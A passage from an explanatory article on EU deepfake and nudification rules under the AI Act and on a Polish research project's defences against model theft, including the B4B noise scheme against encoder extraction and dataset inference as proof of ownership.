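Article 50 of the AI Act requires those who use AI to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. The duty has applied since August 2026, with a lighter version for obvious satire and an exemption for private, non-professional use. It may make advertisers and campaign staff more careful, but people already committing fraud are unlikely to label their work. Platforms are easier to regulate, and according to the Polish digital ministry, the largest ones must also label generated content that may mislead users. Batorski doubts the platforms' motivation, because controversial clips attract attention and therefore bring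 in money.

A court ruling that Wróblewski cites may be more useful against investment fraud. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice decided, in a case about Russmedia, that an online marketplace must check whether the personal data in an advertisement belong to the advertiser. If they don't, the advertiser must show consent. A similar check on paid advertising elsewhere could stop a false presidential endorsement without anyone having to identify the model that made it.

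Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has also banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people (European Commission, 2026, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*). The ban covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material too. Neither Polish case falls under it, but output verification might be more useful under the ban than in those cases, because the target is a provider. If a victim's picture matched an app's model, that would be evidence against the app's operator, unless the operator had built the app on a downloadable model that others also use.

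Trzciński doesn't seem to have commented publicly on deepfakes. On misinformation, he seems to have discussed only press claims about jobs. His known remarks on regulation concern the AI Act in general.

### Protecting a model from copying

The project's third task continues the work in *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023), which Trzciński, Boenisch and Dziedzic co-authored. The paper presents a defence against the theft of encoders, models that turn an input such as a picture into a long list of numbers describing it. Companies sell access to encoders online, and customers use these lists to build their own programs, for example to sort products. A dishonest customer can collect enough lists to train a copy of the encoder for a fraction of the original cost. Most earlier defences only helped the owner recognise a stolen copy afterwards, and those that intervened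 during the theft made the service noticeably worse for everyone.

B4B relies on a difference in what customers ask for. Someone who sorts photographs of clothes gets descriptions that resemble each other, while someone who wants to copy the whole encoder needs descriptions of all kinds of things. The defence has three parts:

- **Counting.** The provider divides the space of possible descriptions into regions, or buckets, and counts how many each customer has reached.
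- **Noise.** The provider adds random noise to the descriptions, and the noise grows steeply as a customer fills more buckets.
- **Scrambling.** Each account receives its descriptions in a different form, for instance with the numbers in another order, so a thief can't simply combine the results from several accounts.

The amount of noise is σ = λ(e^(ln(α/λ) · E/β) − 1), where E is the share of buckets the customer has filled. The provider chooses α, which is roughly the noise when E reaches a given share β, and λ, a small number that keeps the curve flat at the start. With α = 5, β = 0.9 and, for illustration, λ = 0.001, a customer who has filled 10% of the buckets gets noise of about 0.002. At 50% the noise is about 0.11, and at 90% it is about 5.

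In tests with the image encoders SimSiam and DINO, Dubiński and colleagues found that the defence hardly affected honest users and made stolen copies significantly worse. A thief who used several accounts needed more queries and computation, and still got a worse copy. The defence's weak point is its assumption that honest users have narrow tasks, such as recognising house numbers with an encoder trained on a much broader collection. A photo archive indexing its whole collection would fill many buckets for legitimate reasons and get worse results. The method also doesn't transfer easily to image generators, whose customers would see the noise in the pictures they paid for.

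If a thief takes the model's files instead, the owner needs a way to prove where they came from. In the method by Jiang and colleagues, the owner keeps part of the training data secret, and a tester with full access to the suspect model runs a membership test on each secret picture. To be judged stolen, the model must show signs of having been trained on those pictures and also differ clearly from independent models. Each result must be one that chance would produce less than once in a million times. The method is meant for stolen models that the thief has altered, not for new ones trained from scratch.

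Artists rely on the same weak signal in dataset inference, but the company is much better placed to use it. It knows exactly which pictures it used, can set some aside in advance, and had 5,000 of them in the CIFAR-10 experiment. An illustrator has a smaller portfolio and has already published it.

In the project's summary, the researchers advocate treating models as the intellectual property of whoever trained them, because of the investment in data, computing power and manual work. Artists can make much the same argument about the work that went into the data. Both claims can be true, since a company could own a model and still owe money to the people whose pictures it used without permission. But the safeguards can interfere with each other. If an auditor sent thousands of varied pictures to an encoder to check for misuse, B4B would treat the auditor as a thief. Proof of ownership could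 help the artists, however, because a company that shows a court its secret training pictures also reveals whose pictures it used.
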